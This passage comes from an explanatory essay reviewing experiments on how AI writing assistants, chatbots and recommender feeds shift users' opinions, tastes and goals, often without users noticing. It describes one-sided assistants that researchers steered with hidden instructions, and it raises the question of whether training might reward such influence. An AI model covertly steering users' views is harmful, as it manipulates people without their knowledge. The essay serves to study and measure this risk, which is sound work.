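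Researchers could keep the wording of the suggested replies the same and change how they are presented. One group would get the three replies as buttons, in random order, while another would read the same three in a note and then type an answer. If the groups answered Ray differently, the content of the suggestions couldn't explain the difference.

They could then ask everyone to list what they had considered doing, and afterwards to rate a full set of options that included the phone call. Persuasion should change the ratings, while mediation could change the lists without affecting the ratings. If people with buttons listed the call less often but rated it as highly as everyone else did, the buttons would have narrowed what they considered without changing what they preferred.

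Another test is whether a preference weakens when the reason for it is removed. Suppose Joan now favours online appeals over posters because the chatbot told her that they bring in more volunteers. Good evidence that this is false should weaken her preference. If she favours them because the chatbot drafts them in seconds, that evidence should have little effect, but losing the drafting feature should weaken her preference a lot.

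Checking again after the suggestions are turned off would also help. If Joan goes back to ringing her volunteers, as drivers speed up again after a speed bump, the program changed what she did but probably not what she wanted. If she still emails them months later, and ranks a phone call lower than she did before she had the program, her preference has changed too.

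## How writing suggestions change opinions

Joan's suggested replies could change what she writes without changing what she thinks. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested for both effects in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 people in the United States to reply to a post about whether social media is good for society, on a mock-up of the discussion site Reddit. A third wrote without suggestions. The others saw suggested text in grey about a second and a half after they stopped typing, and could accept it word by word with the tab key. The suggestions came from GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. For one group, hidden instructions directed the model to argue that social media is good for society, and for the other, that it is bad.

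A separate panel of 500 people judged the sentences. Participants whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. The effect was strongest among people who finished in under 160 seconds, so haste explains some of it. But it was still clear among those who took four to six minutes, and on average people wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words.

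Afterwards, everyone answered a survey without the assistant. Of the people who had used the favourable assistant, 45% said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The favourable assistant shifted opinion by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19, less than half the effect on the writing, which was about 0.5.

Some participants may have tailored their answers to what they thought the researchers wanted to hear, but only about 14% guessed that the study might concern the assistant's effect on opinions. Most also didn't notice the assistant's slant. Only 10% of those who already agreed with it and 30% of those who disagreed said its suggestions were unbalanced. Only about a third of those who agreed and a fifth of those who disagreed thought it had inspired or changed their argument.

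Jakesch and colleagues did not ask participants for their opinions beforehand, in case stating a view committed them to it. They asked at the end what participants had thought before taking part, and even those answers differed by 14% of a standard deviation depending on the assistant. The researchers had assigned the assistants at random, so the groups' earlier opinions should have been similar on average. The assistant may therefore have changed how some people remembered their earlier opinions.

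### Five topics, a list of arguments and two warnings

Several of the same researchers later ran two more experiments, with 2,582 people in all, to find out whether the effect came from writing with the assistant or just from reading its arguments (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*).

In the first experiment in Dolan's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026), 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in education. One group wrote alone. Another received suggestions of about 24 words from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, all favouring standardised tests. A third read a list of the model's arguments and then wrote without its suggestions. Everyone then gave their opinion on standardised testing in a survey that included unrelated topics to hide its purpose.

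On a scale where 1 meant no, 3 meant not sure and 5 meant yes, people who had written with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than those who had written alone. That is the average shift you would get if almost half the group had moved one point. The list had a weaker effect. If the assistant had changed minds only by telling people things they didn't know, the list should have worked about as well.

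In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. This time the researchers measured opinions weeks before the writing task. The assistant, now running on GPT-4, leaned conservative or liberal depending on the topic. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes a participant who typed "In my view," and received a suggestion that the death penalty should be illegal because the Eighth Amendment prohibits cruel and unusual punishment. People with the assistant moved from their earlier opinions towards its position, while those who wrote alone did not. Because it measured opinions beforehand, this experiment is better evidence of a change than the 2023 study, and it extends the result to subjects on which many people already have firm views.

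The researchers also told some participants that the assistant was biased, either before they wrote or straight after. They expected this to help, because similar warnings have had some success against misinformation, but neither made any difference to the shift. "Nothing helped," said Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

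According to Science News, about three-quarters of the people who used the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that it had influenced their thinking. Some of them may have been right, since an average shift of half a point could come from a minority whose opinions changed a lot. The experiment therefore can't show that any particular person who denied the influence was mistaken.

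### Three explanations

Suppose the museum's trustees ask Joan to write a page on whether to charge for entry. She has no firm view, but the assistant keeps suggesting reasons to charge, and by the end she favours charging. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that psychologists have several explanations for why changing what people write might change what they think, and that the experiments were not designed to show which is right.

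One explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when they have acted against their own views. Joan accepts a sentence in favour of charging, notices that it conflicts with her doubts, and gives them up. According to self-perception theory, people without strong attitudes infer what they think from what they do, as an onlooker would. Joan rereads her page, sees four reasons to charge, and concludes, without any discomfort, that she must be in favour. According to the "biased scanning" explanation, the suggestions have made reasons to charge easier to recall, so those reasons come to mind first when a trustee asks for her opinion.

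Reading the arguments in a list had a weaker effect on people's opinions than writing with the assistant. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that the assistant works partly by leading people to put its viewpoints into their own writing. Easier recall could also explain the difference, because people saw the list once, before they began, while the assistant offered a new argument each time they paused. An argument may be easier to remember when it arrives just as someone is wondering what to say next. The comparison shows that how people encounter the arguments matters, but it doesn't establish which of the three processes is responsible.

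In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) had 19 people write about social media with a one-sided assistant, then played each session back to them and asked what they had been thinking. Many had stopped working out their own views and instead considered whether they agreed with the latest suggestion, and they agreed easily. One had meant to write mostly about benefits but accepted critical suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because they "weren't wrong". Another said they would never have thought of misinformation and hate speech without the assistant.

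Bhat and colleagues also reanalysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. On average, people took 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5% sooner, because they spent so much time reading. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic, such as loneliness, roughly quadrupled the odds that a person wrote about it. When the researchers counted only the words people typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high.

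Some of that association probably reflects the writer's influence on the suggestions. The model continues whatever the writer has begun, so someone who starts a sentence about loneliness will get a suggestion about loneliness. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their work isn't strictly causal. In the 2023 experiment, however, people randomly assigned the critical assistant devoted more of their text to addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote without an assistant.

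These results fit the easier-recall explanation well, but they don't rule out the other two. People who elaborate on a suggested idea with examples from their own lives could also infer a view from what they wrote, or feel they have to live up to it.

Writing can also shift people's opinions without an assistant. In *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity* (2025), some participants wrote from the opposing side of an issue. About 68% of them had softened their stance straight afterwards and 46% at a later follow-up, compared with about 14% at follow-up among people who had defended their own side. The writing groups were small, and these differences weren't statistically significant after adjustment. If the effect is real, easier recall of the arguments explains it better than self-perception theory does, because participants knew they had made those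 arguments on instruction and had little reason to take them for their own opinion.

### People who accepted no suggestions

About 30% of the people who used the assistant in the standardised testing experiment accepted none of its words, but according to Dolan, their opinions shifted too. This is the study's most surprising result and may be its most useful for choosing between the explanations, but it should be interpreted cautiously.

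The researchers chose at random who saw suggestions, but participants decided whether to accept any. Those who accepted none may have differed from the rest before they started. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If the same happened here, those who accepted none would have begun further from the assistant's position than the average person writing alone, and simply comparing the two groups would understate how far they moved. But some people may have accepted none because they already favoured testing and had plenty to say, and they would have ended up close to the assistant's position without its help.

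Measuring opinions beforehand, as in the second experiment, only partly solves this problem. People who give an extreme answer one week tend to give a milder one some weeks later, whatever they did in between. If the participants who didn't accept suggestions included many strong opponents of the assistant's position, their answers would have drifted towards it anyway. Ruling this out would require comparing them with people who started with the same views but wrote without the assistant.

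Williams-Ceci said that attitudes shifted "even including participants who did not actually accept the suggestions". This could describe an average across all participants, and a shift in that average could still come mainly from those who accepted suggestions. Dolan and Scientific American both describe a shift among the participants who did not accept them, which is a stronger claim and would help to separate the explanations.

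If people who accepted no suggestions did change their opinions, dissonance and self-perception can explain the change only through the words those people typed themselves. Suppose Joan ignores the suggestion "A small fee would pay for school visits" but then writes her own sentence about how much the museum needs money for school visits. She has still written down a reason to charge. The reanalysis by Bhat and colleagues suggests this could happen quite often. Easier recall could explain the change even if Joan had only read the suggestion.

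The explanations make different predictions about people who argue against a suggestion. Two of the interviewees said that suggestions they disagreed with made them want to write the opposite. If Joan responds to the line about school visits with a paragraph against charging, dissonance and self-perception both predict that she won't move towards favouring a fee, because her own text gives her no reason to. If easier recall is the cause, she might still move a little, because she now has the argument for charging in mind along with her reply.

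Researchers could avoid the selection problem by randomly giving some people an editor that displays suggestions but has no key to accept them. This group would include people who would otherwise have accepted many suggestions. If their opinions shifted as much as those of people who could accept suggestions, accepting them would hardly matter. Researchers could then compare how far each person's own sentences leaned with how far their opinion moved, which would help separate easier recall from the other two explanations.

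### Whether the influence outlasts the assistant

Neither writing study checked whether the change in opinion lasted, though Jakesch and colleagues thought the change they had caused was "likely transient". Studies of chatbot conversations have had mixed results. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) measured the attitudes of 2,782 people again 5 to 10 months after a human or an AI had tried to persuade them. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found no such fading over two weeks. After a chatbot had pushed people towards a stricter view, their average rating of how immoral something was rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and it was 4.7 at the follow-up. But the paper's statistics imply that this comparison included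 only 26 people, and the follow-up came much sooner than in the other study. Both studies concern open persuasion, so they are only a rough guide to autocomplete.

Two sets of experiments tested whether people keep judging as an AI does when they can't see its answer, which is closer to habit.

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people sets of twelve faces for half a second and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. They then trained an image classifier on these answers, and it labelled 65% of new sets "more sad". It exaggerated the bias because favouring the more common answer improves a model's predictions when the training data is noisy.

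A new group of 50 people then did the task with this classifier. They gave their own answer on every trial before seeing the classifier's, so they could not copy it. The share of their answers that were "more sad" still rose from 49.9% before they used the classifier to 56.3%, and reached 61.4% in the last of six rounds. People who saw other people's answers instead showed no such increase.

In another experiment, participants estimated how many dots on a screen were moving to the right, with help from an accurate algorithm, a biased one and a noisy one. The accurate algorithm made their own estimates more accurate by as much as the biased one made them more biased, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more. Glickman and Sharot also showed 100 people pictures of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which were of white men. Participants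 chose a white man as the most likely financial manager 32% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38% of the time afterwards, when the pictures were no longer on display. A control group who looked at abstract patterns showed no such increase.

The clearest test of whether an AI's influence lasts after it stops helping is *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023). Participants diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common in images of tissue. Half of them received advice from a fictitious AI, which was always wrong on samples with a 40/60 split and correct on the rest. With the advice, people got 35% of the 40/60 samples wrong, compared with 6% for people working alone. After the advice stopped, they still got 18% wrong, compared with 5% for those who had worked alone throughout. They were also more likely to apply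 the AI's mistake to samples with equal numbers of each colour, which they had never seen it classify.

Noticing the AI's mistakes did not protect people completely. In a repeat of the experiment, about 81% of participants noticed that some of its advice was wrong, but the people who had lost its help showed no significant drop in errors. Practising alone first did not help much either. People who had a 7% error rate by themselves had a 37% error rate once the AI began advising them. Naaman told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before asking an AI for help, so that he knows the idea started with him. That may work better for essays than for tissue samples, but the high error rate after solo practice is a reason to test it.

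Vicente and Matute write of influence "in the long term", though their unaided trials came in the same session as the advice. They also point out that people may just have been slow to start looking carefully again once the advice stopped. That would explain the 18% without anyone having learned a new rule, but it fits less well with the repeat experiment, where errors stayed high. In both sets of studies, most tasks had a correct answer, and getting a colour wrong doesn't show that someone has come to want something else. The studies do show that an AI's influence can continue after its output disappears.

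### Why the warnings may have failed

In later experiments with the same tissue task, described in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) told some participants that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. After the advice had stopped, warned participants misjudged 13% to 14% of the samples on which the AI had been wrong, while unwarned participants misjudged 24% to 31%. In another experiment, though, warned people still made more errors than people who had never had the AI's help. ChatGPT was also less able to talk people out of economic misconceptions when they thought it was politically biased, according to *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*.

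The difference probably arises because a warning only helps people who can act on it. Someone judging a tissue sample can ignore the label and look at the cells, and someone talking to a chatbot can treat it as another party and discount what it says. Joan can't work out whether the museum should charge for entry by examining the text on her screen more closely. And once she has turned a suggestion into a sentence about her own volunteers, it's no longer obvious which part to discount.

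The failed warnings also help to distinguish the three explanations. A person who knows that a biased tool prompted her words has an excuse for them, which should ease any discomfort and give her a reason not to infer her opinion from what she wrote. If dissonance or self-perception were the main cause of the shift, a warning should therefore have reduced it at least somewhat. Easier recall fits the failure better, since knowing where an argument came from does not make anyone forget it. This supports the recall explanation but doesn't prove it, because many participants may have felt so in control of their writing that the excuse never occurred to them. One of the people Bhat and colleagues interviewed denied any influence on the grounds of having rejected some suggestions.

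### From one-sided assistants to ordinary ones

The researchers built these assistants to be one-sided. In the 2023 study, 86% of the full sentences that GPT-3 suggested took the intended side. The model tended to follow people who argued strongly for the other view, so Jakesch and colleagues had to insert a second hidden instruction just before each writer's latest sentence. An ordinary assistant, which has no such instruction, might mostly help people continue the argument they had already begun. That could strengthen their opinions, but none of these experiments tested it.

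Ordinary assistants also have slants that nobody intended, and millions of people may use assistants with the same slant. Naaman told Science News that moving 20,000 people in Pennsylvania would be enough to flip an election. His number may be right, but the experiments measured survey answers on the day of writing, and a person can move from 3 to 4 on a scale and still vote the same way.

Each participant also used the assistant only once, for a few minutes, on a topic the researchers had chosen. Repeated use might strengthen the effect, as it did over six rounds of judging faces, or people might learn to ignore the slant. A single session is also too short to show what happens when an assistant becomes transparent in use. Many of the interviewees were very aware of the suggestions, and one typed fast to keep them from appearing. But two others read the first few carefully and then began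 pressing tab before they had read the whole sentence. An assistant can evidently change opinions while users still notice it, but it is still unknown whether it changes them more once users stop noticing.

Finally, the writing experiments measured attitudes rather than goals. Joan might finish her page for the trustees half a point more favourable to an entry fee without ever adopting the goal of introducing one. To find out whether she had adopted it, researchers would have to look at what she did over the following months, such as whether she put the fee on the trustees' agenda or spent an afternoon working out prices.

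## How far recommendations change tastes and views

Recommenders are systems that select or rank films, videos, posts or products for each user. Researchers have followed people using them for much longer than people using writing assistants, and some experiments lasted for months on sites that people already used. Recommenders usually select from things that other people have made, so the results are only indirect evidence about assistants, but they help show which kinds of influence are common and which are rare.

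### Four effects of a recommender

Suppose Joan joins a film site that shows her eight of its thousands of films each evening. The site changes which films she sees on offer. It may change what she chooses, if she watches a Korean thriller she would never have heard of otherwise. It may also change how she rates what she watches. If the site shows a prediction that she will love the thriller, she might give it four stars instead of three. Finally, it may change what she wants even after she leaves. A year later, she might look for thrillers at the library instead of the costume dramas she used to borrow.

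People often mistake evidence that recommendations affect what users watch for evidence that they change users' tastes. If a company finds that most of what its users watch comes from recommendations, it still doesn't know whether their tastes have changed. A user might watch a recommended thriller and decide that she was right to avoid thrillers.

The least surprising effect is on what people see, since recommenders select and rank content. The term "filter bubble" can mislead, because it suggests a complete separation from other views. According to *Consensus or conflict?*, a review of research on recommenders and polarisation, the evidence better fits a narrower range of content.

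### Why people watch recommended films

A recommendation could lead someone to watch a film just by bringing it to her attention, or by telling her she would probably enjoy it. In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) separated these explanations in a six-month experiment with about 1,000 users of MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films but doesn't show them.

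For each user, the researchers took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and put them in groups of three with similar predictions. In each group, they randomly chose one film that the site could recommend in the "top picks" row on the user's home page. They randomly chose another that could appear only in a survey, which showed its title and poster and asked how the user expected to rate it. The site left the third film out of both.

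In the groups where at least one film had appeared, users went on to watch about 1.2% of the films the site had held back, 1.4% of those that could appear only in the survey, and about 3% of those it could recommend. Bringing a film to someone's attention therefore explained little of the difference. The result is less clear if every new rating counts as a viewing, because the survey alone then added 1.1 percentage points and recommendation added another 1.3. The researchers preferred a stricter measure because people sometimes rate films they saw long ago.

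The researchers also asked users how certain they were of their expected ratings. On average, a recommendation did not make people more certain or bring their expectations closer to the site's prediction. It did affect people who had been unsure. For the least certain, the paper's estimates imply that it narrowed the gap between expectation and prediction by about a twentieth of a star. This probably understates the effect, because a film dropped out of the comparison once the user had watched it, and users were most likely to watch the films whose recommendations convinced them most. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations*, the 2026 version of the study, adds that recommendations shape beliefs and viewing most among less experienced consumers.

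Recommendations can change what people watch without changing their tastes. Someone who learns that a film suits her and watches it is acting on the taste she already had. But each choice can influence the next. After watching a film, users became more certain about similar ones, and they were more likely to watch films they felt certain about. Someone could therefore end up watching mostly thrillers without coming to like them more than costume dramas.

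### Ratings and first impressions

Cosley, Lam and colleagues tested whether a recommender affects people's opinions of things they have already tried (*Is seeing believing?*, 2003). They asked people to rate films they had rated before. The new ratings were usually consistent with the old ones when people saw no prediction from the system, but moved towards the prediction when they saw one.

These people were rating films from memory, so they may have used the prediction to fill in what they had forgotten. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) reduced that problem in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* by asking people to rate a television programme immediately after watching it. The researchers set the displayed predictions artificially high or low, and viewers' ratings again moved towards them. Psychologists call this effect anchoring, in which people's estimates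 move towards a number they have just seen.

A viewer might give a programme a higher rating without having enjoyed it more, if she was unsure whether it deserved three stars or four. So in *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers’ Willingness to Pay*, the same researchers assigned star ratings to songs at random and measured what people would pay. People were willing to pay more for songs with more stars. This makes the effect less likely to be a quirk of rating scales, but someone might also pay more because she trusts the stars and expects to like the song more over time. To establish a change of taste, researchers would have to find out whether she still played the song more often months later, after forgetting its rating.

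Recommenders learn from users' ratings, and Cosley and colleagues pointed out that ratings influenced by a prediction may be less useful for recommending films to other users. In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (2019), Adomavicius and colleagues later tested ways of displaying ratings that might reduce this bias.

Recommendations can also affect how people judge strangers. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with 782 people. Each person looked at 24 faces and picked the character traits that best matched their first impression of each one. Raters in earlier research had scored how strongly they associated each trait with men or women, so the researchers could measure how stereotyped each person's choices were. Everyone then judged 24 new faces with the help of recommendations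 that they thought came from an AI, but that the researchers had prepared in advance.

Participants' choices became more stereotyped when the recommended traits matched the stereotype. When the traits went against it, the stereotyping disappeared and even reversed, although these recommendations had less influence than the stereotypical ones. In two of the experiments, participants read a short description of each person, which OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had written around traits the researchers chose. Recommendations that went against the stereotype were more persuasive as descriptions than as highlighted words without an explanation.

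People made all these choices with the recommendations in front of them, so the experiments show that a recommender can change which traits people pick, but not that it changed the stereotypes they held. A lasting effect is possible, because when Vicente and Matute removed the AI's advice in their tissue experiment, people went on making some of its mistakes. Allan and colleagues could test for a lasting effect by adding a third set of faces with no recommendations.

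### Slanted videos

Critics have argued that YouTube's recommendations draw people towards extreme political views. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They ran four experiments with 8,883 people on a website they built to resemble YouTube, using videos about gun control or the minimum wage.

In three of the experiments, participants saw an opening video and then chose what to watch next from four recommendations, up to a total of five videos. For some participants, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched, while for others the recommendations were split evenly between the two sides. Participants reported their opinions roughly a week before the session and again straight after it. The session lasted 23 minutes on average.

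The slanted recommendations changed what people watched, raising the share of liberal videos among liberals' choices by 6 percentage points and lowering it among conservatives' choices by 12. They hardly changed anyone's opinions. The exceptions came from one of the two minimum-wage experiments, in which opinions became more conservative by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 among conservatives and by 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video. A shift of 0.04 would result if 16% of people moved up one level on every five-point question in the survey.

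This is good evidence that a slanted recommender can't radicalise large numbers of people in one sitting. But the slant changed viewing only slightly. Each person made at most four choices, so a difference of 6 to 12 percentage points is less than half a video per person. Liberals and conservatives also began with a video from their own side, whichever version of the recommender they used.

The videos themselves had more influence than the recommender. Among moderates who got slanted recommendations, those who started with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who started with a liberal one. In the fourth experiment, people watched a fixed sequence without choosing, and moderates again moved towards the side they had watched. It made no difference whether the videos became more extreme as the sequence went on.

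Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out effects that take months or years to develop, or effects on a small group of vulnerable people.

### Feeds that researchers changed for weeks or months

Other experiments changed what people saw on their own social media accounts. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,256 users of X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. Participants installed a browser extension that used a language model to identify posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party. For a week, the extension moved these posts down some people's feeds and inserted more of them into other people's, while control groups kept their normal ranking.

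People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than the control group did, on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who saw more of them felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate the size of each change to three years or more of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. The estimates are imprecise, and the true warming effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. People's anger and sadness also changed while they scrolled, but the survey after the experiment showed no lasting difference in either.

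About 74% of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience of X. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University's news site that users basically couldn't notice the reranking. This isn't evidence of transparency in use, because someone else had made the selection out of sight, as when Joan's agent declines a meeting.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the algorithm that X was using in the summer of 2023. The researchers paid active users in the United States to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. Some had to switch feeds, and others stayed on their usual one. The study was completed by 4,965 people.

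Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users' opinions in a conservative direction. At the end of the study, 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Across all the questions on policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. Users' party allegiance and hostility towards the other party did not change.

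Switching from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one had no detectable effect on political opinions. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this is because people had started following new accounts while using the algorithm, and posts from those accounts would still appear in a chronological feed. After seven weeks, 12% of those who had switched to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8% of those who had not. This could also explain why an earlier experiment that made the same switch on Facebook and Instagram found no effect on political attitudes.

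The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not switch the algorithm on and then off for the same people. Three-quarters of the participants started on the algorithmic feed, X's default. People who had chosen the chronological feed might respond differently to what they see, perhaps because they care more about controlling it. Gauthier and colleagues found that differences in age, education and other measured characteristics did not explain the result, but they can't rule out differences in personality.

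An experiment that only removes a recommender can't show that the recommender never influenced its users. A person who has used an algorithmic feed for five years may already have changed, and she won't necessarily change back after a few weeks on another feed.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) is the largest and longest of these feed experiments. It tested changes to the desktop feeds of Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election. The 9,386 participants kept the normal ranking or got one of five alternatives. For example, one alternative moved constructive posts up, and another added news from reliable sources across the political spectrum.

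Taken together, the alternative rankings reduced an index of hostility between parties by about 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. They expect a platform could achieve more by adopting such a ranking itself, partly because the extension couldn't change what people saw in their phone apps.

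### Why the results differ

Longer exposure doesn't by itself explain which experiments found an effect. A week of reranking changed feelings towards the other party by about two degrees, and several months of reranking in the later trial changed them by no more than that. If the effect kept growing by two degrees a week, it would exceed 50 degrees after six months. The experiments used different rankings and slightly different measures, so they don't prove that the effect stops growing, but they give little support to the idea that small daily effects simply add up.

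The choice of outcome seems to matter more, since a survey that measures the wrong attitude could miss a real effect. Each experiment may have changed the attitudes its posts were about. Piccardi and colleagues singled out posts that attacked the other party, and they shifted hostility between parties in a week. Gauthier and colleagues studied X's algorithm, which showed people more conservative posts in general, along with more entertainment and less from news organisations. They found a change in opinions on current events but none in hostility between parties. They suggest that hostility is harder to shift in a short time, but that may be the weaker explanation, given Piccardi and colleagues' result.

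Recommendations should have less effect on people who already hold strong views. The MovieLens results fit this, since recommendations had the most effect on people who were unsure. The political evidence for it is weaker. Liu and colleagues chose the minimum wage partly because it divides people by party less than gun control does. Both of the shifts they found concerned the minimum wage, but they found none in the other minimum-wage experiment in which people chose their videos.

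Finally, a recommender has little influence if it shows people what they would have chosen anyway. In the YouTube experiments, people on both sides picked videos that agreed with them slightly more often than chance, even when the recommendations were balanced. But recommendations may still move people further in a direction they already lean. The shift on X appeared to come mainly from Republicans and independents, who were more receptive to conservative posts than Democrats were. The algorithm probably showed them new posts, and new accounts to follow, that fit views they already found appealing.

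None of the feed experiments measured what people wanted long after the recommender was removed. Piccardi and colleagues sent their final survey the day after the experiment ended, and in the two longer studies people answered while their assigned feeds were still in place. The experiments also measured attitudes rather than preferences or goals. A film site could run a more direct test by recommending extra thrillers to a random half of its users for six months and then turning its recommendations off. Six months later, it could offer everyone a free film from an alphabetical list. If the users who had been recommended extra thrillers still picked more of them, and the site could show that they weren't just choosing titles they recognised, it would have good evidence that it had changed what they wanted.

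### From recommenders to assistants

AI assistants often do a recommender's job. Joan's agent ranks her email, her mail program offers her three replies, and her chatbot might list five places to advertise for volunteers. The evidence about what people see and choose should apply fairly well to these tasks. Joan will probably pick from the options she is shown, and the assistant will influence her most on the subjects she knows least about. She's also unlikely to notice if it changes the order of the options.

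The results from X suggest that studies that take assistants away from users could miss the assistants' influence. Suppose Joan gives up her agent for a month and her priorities stay the same. The agent may still have influenced them, because she keeps the contacts it introduced her to and the regular meetings it put in her calendar, just as users of X kept the accounts they had followed. Researchers would do better to recruit people who haven't used an agent before and give one to a random half of them.

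People can refuse a recommendation by doing nothing, and MovieLens users left about 97% of the recommended films unwatched. But when an agent declines a meeting or orders supplies, its choice stands unless the user intervenes, just as autoplay on video sites starts the next video unless the viewer stops it. Estimates of how often people follow recommendations could therefore be far lower than the rate at which they accept an agent's choices.

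A recommender can also show only what other people have made. Piccardi and colleagues had to take hostile posts from some participants' feeds in order to show more of them to others. An assistant can write something new for one user, with reasons that suit her. The experiments on first impressions suggest that this could matter, since recommendations that went against the stereotype had more influence when GPT-3.5 turned them into a written description. Whether a developer's training rewards such influence is a separate question for both kinds of system.

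The biggest difference between recommenders and writing assistants is whose words the user is dealing with. Joan can see that a recommended video is someone else's work, disagree with the presenter and close it, but a suggested sentence becomes part of her own email and goes out under her name. Cognitive dissonance and self-perception, two possible explanations for how writing suggestions change people's views, both depend on a person having expressed the view herself. They apply much less to someone who only watches a video, so a recommender could fail to change minds where a writing assistant would succeed.

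The one-sided writing assistants that Jakesch and colleagues tested shifted opinions more in a single session than X's algorithm did in seven weeks, but the comparison is unfair because the assistants gave people a much larger dose. Most of the full sentences the assistants suggested took the intended side, while conservative posts made up about 17% of X's algorithmic feed and 15% of its chronological one. This difference in dose may be enough to explain the difference in effect.

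A fairer test would give everyone the same arguments in the same number of words. Some people would read them as strangers' posts in a feed, choosing which ones to open, and others would see them as suggestions while writing their own posts. Both groups would see the arguments one at a time, whereas some participants in the experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues read them as a list. This would show more clearly whether it matters that the words become the user's own.

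## How people come to regard a goal as their own

In January, Joan's chatbot suggests opening the museum one evening a week. She likes the idea, works out a rota and presents the plan to the trustees. By summer, she may sincerely remember the idea as her own.

Researchers use the term "psychological ownership" for the feeling that a text, plan or goal is one's own. According to management researchers Jon Pierce, Tatiana Kostova and Kurt Dirks, it develops as people control a thing, put something of themselves into it and get to know it well. A user can do all of this with a goal that a chatbot proposed, so the user's feeling of ownership is better evidence of what they have done with the goal than of where it came from. Whether the goal is really theirs is a separate, philosophical question.

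### Mistaken explanations

People are often wrong about why they chose something. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to pick the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

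In another of their experiments, students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions that seemed unrelated. Some learned the pair "ocean–moon" before naming a detergent, which the researchers expected to make them think of the brand Tide. Word pairs like this raised the rate of expected answers from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they hardly ever gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

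Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explaining their own choices often pick a cause that sounds plausible, as an onlooker would. The stockings are the weaker evidence for this, because a shopper who examined the stockings from left to right may really have liked the last pair best by the time she reached it. "It felt softer" could then be a true account of her judgement that leaves out what produced it. The word pairs are closer to an assistant's suggestions. Joan could remember everything the chatbot suggested and still explain the evening openings by saying that many local people work during the day, which is a good reason to open in the evening but doesn't show how she came to want it.

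In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) looked for similar mistakes about AI assistants. They asked 50 people who handle email at work to compare pairs of imagined emails and say which they would rather have an AI draft. The emails differed in urgency, the effort they would take to write, the importance of the sender and whether they were routine. Across 750 choices, people tended to want help with the emails that took more effort, while urgency made no difference on average. Yet when the researchers asked them afterwards what had mattered most, they ranked urgency first.

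The paper calls this a "complete preference inversion", but the gap is narrow. People ranked urgency 2.06 on average and effort 2.18, where 1 is the most important. A rule that weighted the four factors by people's stated priorities predicted 57.7% of their choices, compared with 61.3% for a rule based on what they had chosen. An average of zero could also arise if some people wanted help with urgent emails and others preferred to write those themselves. Both groups would be right to say that urgency mattered to them. The study gives some reason to doubt people's accounts of why they want an assistant's help, though less than its authors suggest.

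### Defending a choice one never made

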